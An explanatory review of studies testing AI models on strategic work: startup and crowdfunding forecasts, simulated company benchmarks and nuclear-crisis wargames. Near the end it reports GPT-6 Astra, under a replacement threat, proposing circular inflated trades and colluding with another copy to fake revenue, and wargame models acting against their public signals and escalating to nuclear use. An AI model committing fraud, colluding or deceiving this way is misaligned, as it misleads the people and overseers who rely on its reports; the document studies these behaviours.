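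The 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.87, and it should be slightly wider because the method assumes ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. The same calculation for the best investor gives 0.11 to 0.70. The intervals overlap a good deal, but this doesn't show whether the difference is real, because everyone judged the same projects. A campaign that failed for no visible reason would have lowered both scores, and this shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

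Csaszar and colleagues tested the differences directly with a bootstrap. They drew 30 projects at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated both correlations. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the gap varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the managers was 0.55 (p = 0.001), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor was 0.29 (p = 0.063), which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

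The second comparison is weaker still, because the best of 19 models had more chances to be lucky than the best of three investors. Several versions of GPT-5 scored high, but most versions ranked the projects in very similar ways, so their scores provide little more evidence than a single evaluator's would.

A repeat with 26 new Kickstarter projects gives a better idea of how much of the earlier results was luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.71 to 0.49, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69. The new set was harder because more of the projects raised almost nothing, which made their order close to arbitrary. The strongest models still did well, but no people took part in the repeat, so the comparison with human judgment covers only the first 30 projects.

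### The human competitors

The managers had little reason to try hard. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a small chance of a bonus of $25 to $100. The information sheet described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which rewards guessing what other people will say. The managers had experience managing people or budgets, but they weren't chosen for their knowledge of crowdfunding.

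The managers' score of 0.19 also doesn't describe any individual manager. Together, the 346 managers made 1,038 comparisons, barely more than one for each of the 870 matchups, and none of them saw more than six projects. Their ranking mixed the standards of hundreds of people, while a model applied one set of standards throughout.

The investors had better incentives, as each was paid $400 and the most accurate received another $400. But they were current or recent MBA students with earlier careers in fields such as banking and consulting, and they may never have backed a Kickstarter project. They also had to rank all the projects in one go, a method that Csaszar and colleagues call error-prone and avoided for the models. A much stronger baseline would be a panel of people who run or fund crowdfunding campaigns, making the same pairwise choices as the models.

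### A rule that needs no AI

The tournament also had no simple statistical baseline, but one is easy to build from the published list of projects. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products, which raised 95% of the money, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, with random order within each group, would score 0.54 on average and get about 69% of pairs right. That is slightly better than the best investor and about as good as the average model.

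Choosing a rule after seeing the answers gives it an unfair advantage, so the 26 projects in the repeat are the better test. The rule scores 0.50 on them, about the same as GPT-5 Mini and below the two strongest models.

Much of the gap between people and models may therefore arise because Kickstarter users pay for gadgets and rarely for apps. The models were told to act as crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' instructions referred to startup ventures, which may have made them think of the kind of investing where software companies do well. The best models' predictions reflected more than this preference for gadgets, since 0.74 is well above 0.54 and their lead over the rule persisted in the repeat. But the evidence that they are unusually good at judging new ventures is their lead over the rule, which is much smaller than their lead over the managers.

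### Why models might be better or worse

Csaszar and colleagues give reasons to expect either result. The case for AI starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that limits on attention, memory and computation constrain human decisions. A person may judge the thirtieth summary by a different standard from the first, while a model's standard stays much the same. Csaszar told Smelser that no human has read as much as ChatGPT or has as much time to think about each project.

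The opposing argument is that an original strategy needs a new causal theory, developed under uncertainty too deep for anyone to list the possible outcomes. The strategist's own actions also help determine what happens, so a record of past cases may not help. McBride (2026) similarly argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models' output depends on how often patterns occur in their training data, which suits some strategic tasks but not those that require something truly new.

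Csaszar and colleagues conclude that their results support the case for AI in evaluating options. They accept that Kickstarter may not test the sceptics' objections, because the information is standardized and the results arrive within weeks and depend on the reactions of many ordinary consumers. That seems right. They also argue that a system that only reproduced statistical patterns would not have beaten people on ventures that didn't exist during its training. The rule about physical products undermines this argument, because it is a statistical pattern and it also beat people.

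The researchers compared the models' correlations with their scores on three benchmarks to see which general abilities go with success at the task. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many fields, had a significant relationship with foresight, and it alone explained about a third of the variation between models. MMLU-Pro, which tests broad academic knowledge, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, did not. Csaszar and colleagues take this as a sign that foresight depends more on connecting ideas across fields than on recalling facts. But the study covered only 19 models from a handful of families, so the relationship could just as well reflect how a few developers trained their systems. Both Claude models ranked near the bottom despite strong general benchmark scores, and the smallest Gemma model did better than the largest. No model in the study scored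 above 27% on the exam, so the relationship is weak evidence about later models that score much higher.

### Averaging and mixed teams

Combining forecasts didn't help much here, although it often does because individual errors partly cancel out. An average of the three best models scored about 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor scored 0.67, both below the 0.74 Gemini scored alone. Only the combination of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, and that gain was not significant.

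Running one model many times doesn't help much either, since the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If n runs have an average pairwise correlation of r, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs, so ten runs with r = 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs.

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment makes a good AI forecast worse, but their evidence is narrower than that name suggests. They gave the human and model forecasts equal weight after both were finished, whereas a sensible team would give a weaker forecaster less weight. Nobody in the tournament discussed a project with a model. A firm choosing a forecaster in advance also wouldn't know which of 19 models would come first, so an average that scored 0.69 might well be its safest choice.

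### Other business predictions

Funding predictions elsewhere give mixed results. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 9,000 anonymous profiles of company founders, 9% of whom had gone on to major success, such as selling the company for more than $500 million. When GPT-4o picked a founder, it was right 29% of the time, or 3.2 times as often as chance. Leading venture capital firms do 2.9 times as well as chance in the real market, and six of the nine models beat that figure. DeepSeek-V3 was right 59% of the time but found only 3% of the successful founders. Together these figures imply that it picked around 40 founders in all.

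These founders mostly started their companies between 2010 and 2018, so the models had the benefit of hindsight. The researchers removed names and made most profiles hard to identify, but the models could still use information about which industries produced that decade's successes. The venture firms had to choose without that information, and only from the deals they could get. *VCBench* is therefore weaker evidence than the tournament, even though it has 300 times as many cases.

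Models did worse when they were given little text. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested predictions of which products launched on the website Product Hunt would lead to a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round, within 18 months. In fact, 0.78% did. Three Gemini models received 11 facts about each launch, such as its category and number of votes, but no description of the product. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.044 on average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the successes come. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.034, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.023, and random guessing 0.008.

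The test put the language models at a disadvantage, because the regression was trained on about 47,000 other launches from the same years and the language models were shown none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also allowed very little reasoning. With only 53 successes in the data, the gap between the regression and the best language model could be chance. Still, the result fits the idea that a language model's advantage comes from what it learned from text about products and markets, and that it is less useful when its input is mostly numbers.

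More recently, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reported that a system from the startup Samaya forecast established companies' earnings better than analysts did 40 times out of 50. That would be very unlikely by luck if the system and the analysts had an equal chance of winning each time. But companies tend to report earnings slightly above analysts' estimates, so a forecaster who always guessed slightly above those estimates would also win more often than not. As with Kickstarter, the system should be compared with this simple rule.

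### Ranking options and devising one

Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, divide strategic reasoning into four levels, each with its own question:

1. What will happen if things continue as they are?
2. What will happen if we take a familiar action?
3. What would happen if we did something we have never tried?
4. What new way of doing business would make a desired result possible?

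The Kickstarter task belongs at the first level because the evaluators predicted the results of other people's projects and could not change them. A firm deciding whether to enter a rival's market needs at least the second level, because the chance of a price war depends on its own decision. The firm needs the third level if no one has entered such a market before. Inventing the modular vacuum cleaner required the fourth level, but an evaluator only had to recognize its appeal from a summary.

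Good ranking could still help with invention, since a firm could have a model propose hundreds of strategies and then pick the best. But the tournament's 79% applies to projects that people designed to win over customers. Strategies that one model generated and another ranked highly would be a different population, and the top of the list would contain the ones the ranker overrated most. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues raise the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

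## Running simulated companies

A model running a simulated company makes decisions and has to deal with the results, whereas in the Kickstarter tournament it only judged other people's projects. This is closer to strategic work than a planning problem, a software task or a forecasting question, because a single run requires foresight, planning and responding to change. The model has to estimate what customers will pay, keep enough cash to last until revenue arrives, and change its plan when a competitor improves its product.

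Simulations also make strategy easier to study. A real firm enters a market once, and nobody can tell how much of the result was luck. Researchers can rerun a simulated firm under the same economic conditions with a different manager.

### A software company with hidden customers

Chen and colleagues at Princeton published CEO-Bench in June 2026 and have since revised it. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The run stops early if cash falls below zero.

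The agent has 34 tools, which cover prices, advertising, product development, server capacity, customer support and negotiation with large customers. It can write its own programs and query a database of orders, payments and support requests. But it can't see how satisfied customers are, what they would pay or when a competitor will act, so it has to infer these from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

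The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Customers' tastes drift, the economy expands and contracts, and competitors periodically raise the quality that customers expect. Competitors also copy NovaMind, catching up quickly with improvements to the whole product and more slowly with those aimed at one group of customers.

### From a price rise to cancellations

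Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Satisfaction is the gap between what the customer gets and what the customer expects:

Satisfaction = perceived quality − quality required at the current price

Suppose a subscriber rates NovaMind's quality at 60, and requires 50 at a price of $25 a month and 57 at $30. These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the simulator's rules. If the agent raises the price to $30, the effects arrive at different times:

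1. Subscribers pay every 30 days, so the extra revenue comes in over the following month. Customers who find the new price unacceptable cancel or change plan when their next bill is due.
2. This subscriber stays, but satisfaction drifts down from 10 towards 3. Less satisfied customers report more problems and do less for the company's reputation, so the same advertising brings in fewer new customers.
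3. Some weeks later, a competitor launches a better product, and the quality that customers require rises by 5. At $25, the subscriber would still have been satisfied by a margin of 5. At $30, the product falls short by 2, and the subscriber cancels at the next bill.
4. The cancellation damages NovaMind's reputation again, and some of the damage spreads to related groups of customers.

When an agent running a simulated subscription company raises its price, the change can look like a success in the first month. If subscribers cancel later, after a competitor launches, the launch looks like the cause, even though they would have stayed at the old price. To avoid the loss, the agent has to estimate in advance how many customers are already paying close to the most they will accept, and avoid spending the extra revenue too soon. Once the competitor launches, the agent has to respond before the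 next bills are due.

Some agents did analyse cancellations closely. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped subscribers by plan and start date. Among the longest-standing customers, 71% of those due to renew one plan had cancelled, compared with 3% on another. It used these rates to estimate the following week's revenue.

### Sixteen models and one fixed program

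Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. The table shows a selection.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
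| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | None | 3 of 3 |

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and no model matched the rule-based program.

That program is very simple. It sets three prices at the start ($12, $25 and $55 a month) and never changes them. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for a single group of customers and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. It raises support spending as subscribers increase, and each week it moves server capacity up or down by at most one level to match recent use. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates with large customers.

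The comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) that the models faced, and reported the best one. Similarly, the rule about physical products in the Kickstarter tournament looked good partly because someone chose it after seeing the answers. The program also looks up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's table, while the models had to work it out from sales data.

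Even so, the program's success shows that a simple strategy worth $15 million was available. All the agents could write code, so any of them could have written a similar program and let it run. They failed to find a good strategy and stick to it.

### What the stronger agents did differently

The best agents aimed their product development at particular customers. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget this way, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51% and Grok 4.20 spent 11%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also put more of their advertising into the most effective channel than they would have by choosing at random. In the first weeks, they predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models did. Their notes also contained more "if this happens, do that" plans.

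They also took losses early. In its best run, Fable 5 spent on growth until its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, and it was still revising its plan near the end. Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting, which keeps a company running for a while but builds no income for later, and it finished its best run with about $71,000.

These comparisons cover too few models to show which habits caused the success. The simulator also rewards targeted development by design, since competitors copy it more slowly. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitor made the task much easier, which is better evidence that competition makes it hard.

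GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both made money but lost all their customers. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and had lost all of it by the middle of the run, and Sol had no customers left by day 420. The score counts only cash, so a model loses no points for running down a business that has stopped being profitable, although a real company with $11 million and no customers would have a serious problem.

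### Eight firms in one market

The competitors in CEO-Bench follow programmed rules. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) replaces them with other AI agents. Eight firms start with identical resources, including $500,000 in cash and some inventory, and sell the same three products in one market for 500 days. Every week, the agents set prices, inventory levels and budgets for advertising, development and service without seeing one another's accounts. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus what it started with.

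Yan and colleagues tested eight language models and a rule-based firm. They left one of the nine out of each market, which gave nine line-ups, and ran each line-up with three random seeds, for 27 main runs. Each of the nine therefore has 24 results.

| Manager | Average score | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 | 0 |
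| Rule-based firm | −$47,300 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 |

Three models did better than the rule-based firm and five did worse. GPT-6 Astra made a profit in all 24 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 23. Astra's notes show it repeatedly comparing its stock and capacity with actual sales, then cutting what it didn't need.

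Some of the failures came from basic mistakes. In one run, Doubao Seed 1.8 told the system to keep 10,000 units of each of two products in stock. The resulting orders cost $469,372 and left the company with $57, and it went bankrupt four days later. DeepSeek V4 Pro once set its development and advertising budgets to a combined $138,450 a day and ran out of money before its next weekly decision. The tools take amounts in cents, so it may have misplaced a decimal point.

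The rule-based firm sells at list price, aims its advertising and development at mid-range customers, and spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and support. It is a fairer baseline than the one in CEO-Bench because Yan and colleagues chose its settings in separate simulations with different random seeds. In those simulations, it made an average profit of $72,065 against eight other rule-based firms. Against language models, it lost money, even though the market had one fewer firm and so more potential customers for each. The two markets differ in several ways, but the change from profit to loss fits the idea that a fixed plan works best against predictable competitors.

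### How one firm's gain can lower the total

A firm's profit doesn't show what it did to everyone else. To measure that, Yan and colleagues used a method they call matched replacement:

1. Run the market with all eight language models.
2. Run it again with the same random seed, but put the rule-based firm in one model's place. The other seven managers stay where they were and are free to react.
3. Subtract the second set of scores from the first, for the replaced firm and for the other seven.

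The sum of the two differences is the model's effect on the profits of the whole market. These are the averages over three seeds:

| Model, compared with the rule-based firm | Its own score | The other seven firms | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,360 | +$350,330 | +$466,680 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$131,550 | −$221,220 | −$89,660 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$54,960 | −$518,290 | −$573,250 |

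Sol did better than the rule-based firm would have done in its place, but the other firms lost more than Sol gained. This can happen because customers choose among all the offers in the market. The simulator gives a weight to each offer and to buying nothing, and a customer picks each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

Suppose two firms and the option to buy nothing each have a weight of 1. Out of 900 customers, each firm gets 300. At $27 profit per sale, each earns $8,100. The first firm then doubles its weight by cutting its price and advertising more, which reduces its profit per sale to $20. It now gets 450 customers and earns $9,000, while its competitor gets 225 and earns $6,075. The first firm gains $900, the second loses $2,025, and their combined profit falls by $1,125. Customers may well be better off because they pay less, but the market total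 doesn't include that benefit.

Sol's results fit this pattern. It attracted far more orders than the rule-based firm did, and the other firms lost about $1.07 million in revenue while cutting their spending by only $0.88 million. Alongside Astra, the other firms lost $0.44 million in revenue but cut their spending by $0.79 million, so they ended up ahead.

Sol's effect on the market is less certain than its own success. The total fell with two of the three seeds and rose with the third. When Yan and colleagues looked at how each model affected each competitor, only 4 of the 56 effects were larger than their variation from run to run. One was DeepSeek V4 Pro's negative effect on Doubao, which kept matching DeepSeek's prices and sometimes undercut them, so responding to a competitor's move doesn't always help.

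### Why the two studies do not make a trend

No model beat the rule-based program in CEO-Bench, but three beat the rule-based firm in CEO Arena a few months later. At least part of this change over the summer of 2026 must come from differences between the tests, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished below the program in CEO-Bench and above the rule-based firm in CEO Arena.

CEO-Bench and CEO Arena differ in most important ways. CEO-Bench simulates one company selling subscriptions, while CEO Arena simulates eight selling physical goods. CEO-Bench ranks models by the best of three runs, and CEO Arena ranks them by the average of 24. The rule that models are compared against in CEO-Bench was tuned on the same events the models faced, which made it harder to beat.

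Comparisons within one study are better evidence of progress. In CEO-Bench, the best run ended with $33,000 for GPT-5.5 and $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol, and with $71,000 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $2.4 million for Opus 4.8. In CEO Arena, GPT-6 Astra had a higher average than Sol, and it stayed ahead when the researchers repeated all nine line-ups twice with one of the seeds. Newer models seem to run these companies better, but there are too few results to estimate a doubling time.

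### Four other simulations

Vending-Bench, an early test of this kind from 2025, has an agent run a vending machine business, buying stock and setting prices. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 over a simulated year in the benchmark's second version. The model's balance grew fairly steadily once it had found good products and suppliers, whereas in CEO-Bench it had to invest heavily before seeing any return.

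*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a small simulated firm that takes on contracts. The main difficulties are memory and dishonest clients. About a third of clients secretly increase the work after signing, so the firm misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The agent can see only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook. Notebook use was the strongest predictor of success among 12 models, and failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Half the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than random choice would have. The dishonest clients paid well, and an agent that kept no record of past failures had little reason to avoid them.

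*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an export shop using real product listings from Alibaba.com, with tariffs and customer demand based on real data. Each agent starts with $80,000. Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each, and 51% of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging $188,488. The best of several expert-designed programs, which used only information available to the agents, finished with $436,195. Unlike the program in CEO-Bench, this one keeps updating its demand estimates and adjusts its prices, stock and advertising to match.

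Pan and colleagues also tested whether their simulator rewards good business decisions or tricks. They wrote programs that ignored or misused one part of the market at a time. Choosing products based on evidence about demand earned $63,600 more than buying only the cheapest goods, and sensible behaviour also did better in the four other parts they tested. This is a useful check, though the researchers wrote both the simulator and the definition of sensible behaviour.

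Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, added bargaining. Six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days, and can send one another messages. The model under test runs one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Most of the tested models were newer versions than those in the other studies, and five of the eight earned more on average than a rule-based roaster:

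| Manager of the roaster | Average net income | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $773 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,424 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $863 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $583 |
| Rule-based roaster | $3,163 | $3,475 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $869 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,021 |

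Claude Sonnet 5.5 won partly by bargaining hard with the farmers. Its offers averaged 15% below their asking price, compared with 2–9% for the other models, and it paid about $4 a kilogram when others paid $5 to $7. Much of its lead therefore came out of the farms' profits.

### Few runs, different harnesses and no human managers

Three runs are little evidence of how reliable a manager is. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of three runs of CEO-Bench, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate runs from about 1% to 91%. All the runs used the same random seed, so they can't show how an agent would do in a different economy.

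Ranking by the best run makes this worse because it favours risky management. Suppose a model makes millions in one run out of three on average and goes bankrupt in the other two. It has a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of at least one success in three tries, so it would usually rank near the top, but a firm using it would get only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol came second in this way, despite two bankruptcies.

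CEO Arena's averages are more reliable, though the 24 results for each model come from only three seeds. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed across three sets of runs with the same seed, but Qwen 3.8 Max averaged a loss of $20,000, then a profit of $26,000, then a loss of $52,000, so its place just above zero means little. In CoffeeBench, the gaps between the two leaders and between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rule-based roaster are also too small to be meaningful.

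An agent's earnings also depend on its harness. Chen and colleagues used a simple harness that clears the agent's history each week and keeps only a memory file. When they moved Claude Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, the developers' own coding harnesses, both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. They suspect the cause was the coding harnesses' instructions, which were written for software engineering. Less reasoning also tended to reduce earnings, as six of the eight models in CoffeeBench earned less at their lowest reasoning setting.

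None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. They mainly compare models with programs rather than with people running the same company. Without human scores, it is hard to say whether $12.6 million in CEO-Bench is good. An experienced manager might beat every model, or might go bankrupt by day 200 because they lacked time to study a 19-table database. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with up to $2.2 billion, but this assumes it can win and keep every group of customers, and nobody has run a strategy that comes close.

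### Whether fixed rules can test strategy

A simulator's designers decide in advance how customers react, so an agent can in principle learn the rules and exploit them. Chen and colleagues built CEO-Bench's changing world to test adaptation, but the best strategy they ran was a fixed program that hardly adapts. This may only mean that the models adapted badly, since a steady plan can beat a series of poor changes. Even so, a score below the program's $15.76 million can't by itself show that an agent needed to adapt better.

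CEO Arena is less open to this objection because the competitors are models that learn and react, so no rules written beforehand describe what they will do. Its customers still follow a formula, and every firm knows that the market will close on day 500. In one run, GPT-6 Astra stopped ordering stock on day 490 and sold off what it had, which was the right move under the scoring rules. Real firms seldom know when they will close, and they have to preserve the value of the business for its owners.

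Fixed rules also limit how inventive an agent can be. Of the four levels that Csaszar, Lee and colleagues describe, these simulations cover the second (the effects of familiar actions), some of the third (the effects of untried actions), and very little of the fourth (inventing a new way of doing business). A firm in CEO Arena can't borrow money, buy a competitor or agree a truce. Chen and colleagues represent NovaMind's product as a single quality number because they had found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing the product.

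CoffeeBench gives models more freedom, since firms can propose any trade to one another. Sugiura and colleagues, who were watching for inflated trades, told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the two roasters sell each other the same amount of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could record $30,000 in revenue. When another copy of Astra ran the second roaster, the two copies made such trades in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. The inflated trades stopped when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions that either banned fraud or warned of an audit.

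Astra found an action that no tool or instruction suggested, persuaded a competitor to join in and met its target. But circular trading is a well-known accounting fraud, so the model only had to recognise that it would work in a new setting. The trades also did nothing for the business, because they did not increase coffee sales to consumers.

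## Simulated nuclear crises

A simulated crisis between two states tests an agent's foresight and its responses to an opponent. The opponent is the main problem, because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation. In most of the simulated companies, a competitor affects the agent only through the market, by cutting a price or improving a product.

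In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

### How a turn works

The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. Across seven scenarios, the stakes range from a test of an alliance to the survival of a regime.

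Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 steps between surrender and nuclear war. The models see only verbal descriptions of the steps, but Payne gives each step a number for scoring and analysis. These are some of them:

| Value | Step |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender unconditionally |
| −5 | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
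| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centers with nuclear weapons |

The side that chooses the higher step gains territory, and a bigger gap between the steps means a bigger gain. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Each turn has three phases:

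1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at judging such things.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next step and says how confident it is.
3. **Decision.** It issues a public signal of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal.

### Measuring a bluff

The models choose both a signal and an action, so researchers can distinguish a model that always meant to hold back from one that threatened more than it meant to do. Signals and actions use the same scale, which lets Payne subtract the signal from the action. GPT-5.2 once signaled 350 and acted at 80, a gap of −270, which is a bluff. Claude once signaled 175 and acted at 850, a gap of +675, so its attack went far beyond what it had announced.

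Payne counts a signal as honest if the action comes within 50 points of it. By that measure, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude matched its signal in 84% of low-stakes moves (below 200 points), but it went further than it had signaled in 60% of high-stakes moves (above 500).

Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The gaps are real, but the evidence of intent is weaker. In the note Payne quotes as Claude's admission, Claude explains why its move goes beyond the one it expects from its opponent, but doesn't mention its signal. In its notes, Gemini does call its unpredictable reputation a tool, but the briefing had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

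According to Payne's detailed account of a turn, neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted. A false signal therefore can't mislead the opponent on that turn and can only change how much the opponent trusts later signals.

### Win rates and deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

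| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most. The median of its highest step in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. On the last turn of a race for mineral deposits, it noted that it was behind and had no later turn to recover, then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

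Most of Claude's decline came from its games against GPT-5.2. Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one, while its record against Gemini fell from 3–0 to 2–1. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.06 for both Claude's decline and GPT-5.2's improvement. The two results share six games, so they are not independent evidence.

The deadline may not be the cause either, because the deadline games also had different stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the models' government faced overthrow and they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Payne reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. This supports the deadline explanation, but Payne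 gives no figures for those rounds. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

### Predicting the opponent

Payne measured foresight as the distance between the step a model predicted and the step its opponent took:

| Model | Average error | Average of actual minus predicted | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
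| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents, and Gemini expected too little. Claude had almost no bias in either direction.

The average errors are hard to interpret because the steps are unevenly spaced. An error of 85 points covers most of the conventional steps but is smaller than a single step between 250 and 950. Some of GPT-5.2's predictions were also easy. About 80 of its roughly 280 predictions came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125. Payne gives no simple baseline, such as the error from assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move.

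The worst mistakes came when an opponent changed its behavior. In one standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat and lost on that turn.

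### Why no model backed down

Eight of the 30 steps are concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move any of them made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

By Payne's count, 95% of games included the use of nuclear weapons. That count includes every step from 450 up, although two of those steps (850 and 950) are threats. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that no model chose 450 or higher in more than 11% of its moves. Games averaged about 31 moves across both sides, so even a 10% chance per move would produce at least one such move in 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹).

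The rules also reward escalation. A side that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes more, and several scenarios include warnings that the state will lose allies or face new challenges if it backs down. The simulator also adds accidents, which raise some nuclear-level moves by one to three steps and never lower them. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear attacks, as reported in the forum post. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and the simulator raised both to 1,000. Both games ended immediately with Gemini's defeat, so accidents may have contributed to GPT-5.2's record under deadlines too.

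*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that a game's design affects whether AI players escalate. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, the states avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

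Earlier models also escalated. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Two of the five, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. The nations also had stated goals and had to choose from 27 actions, so the study can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of the game.

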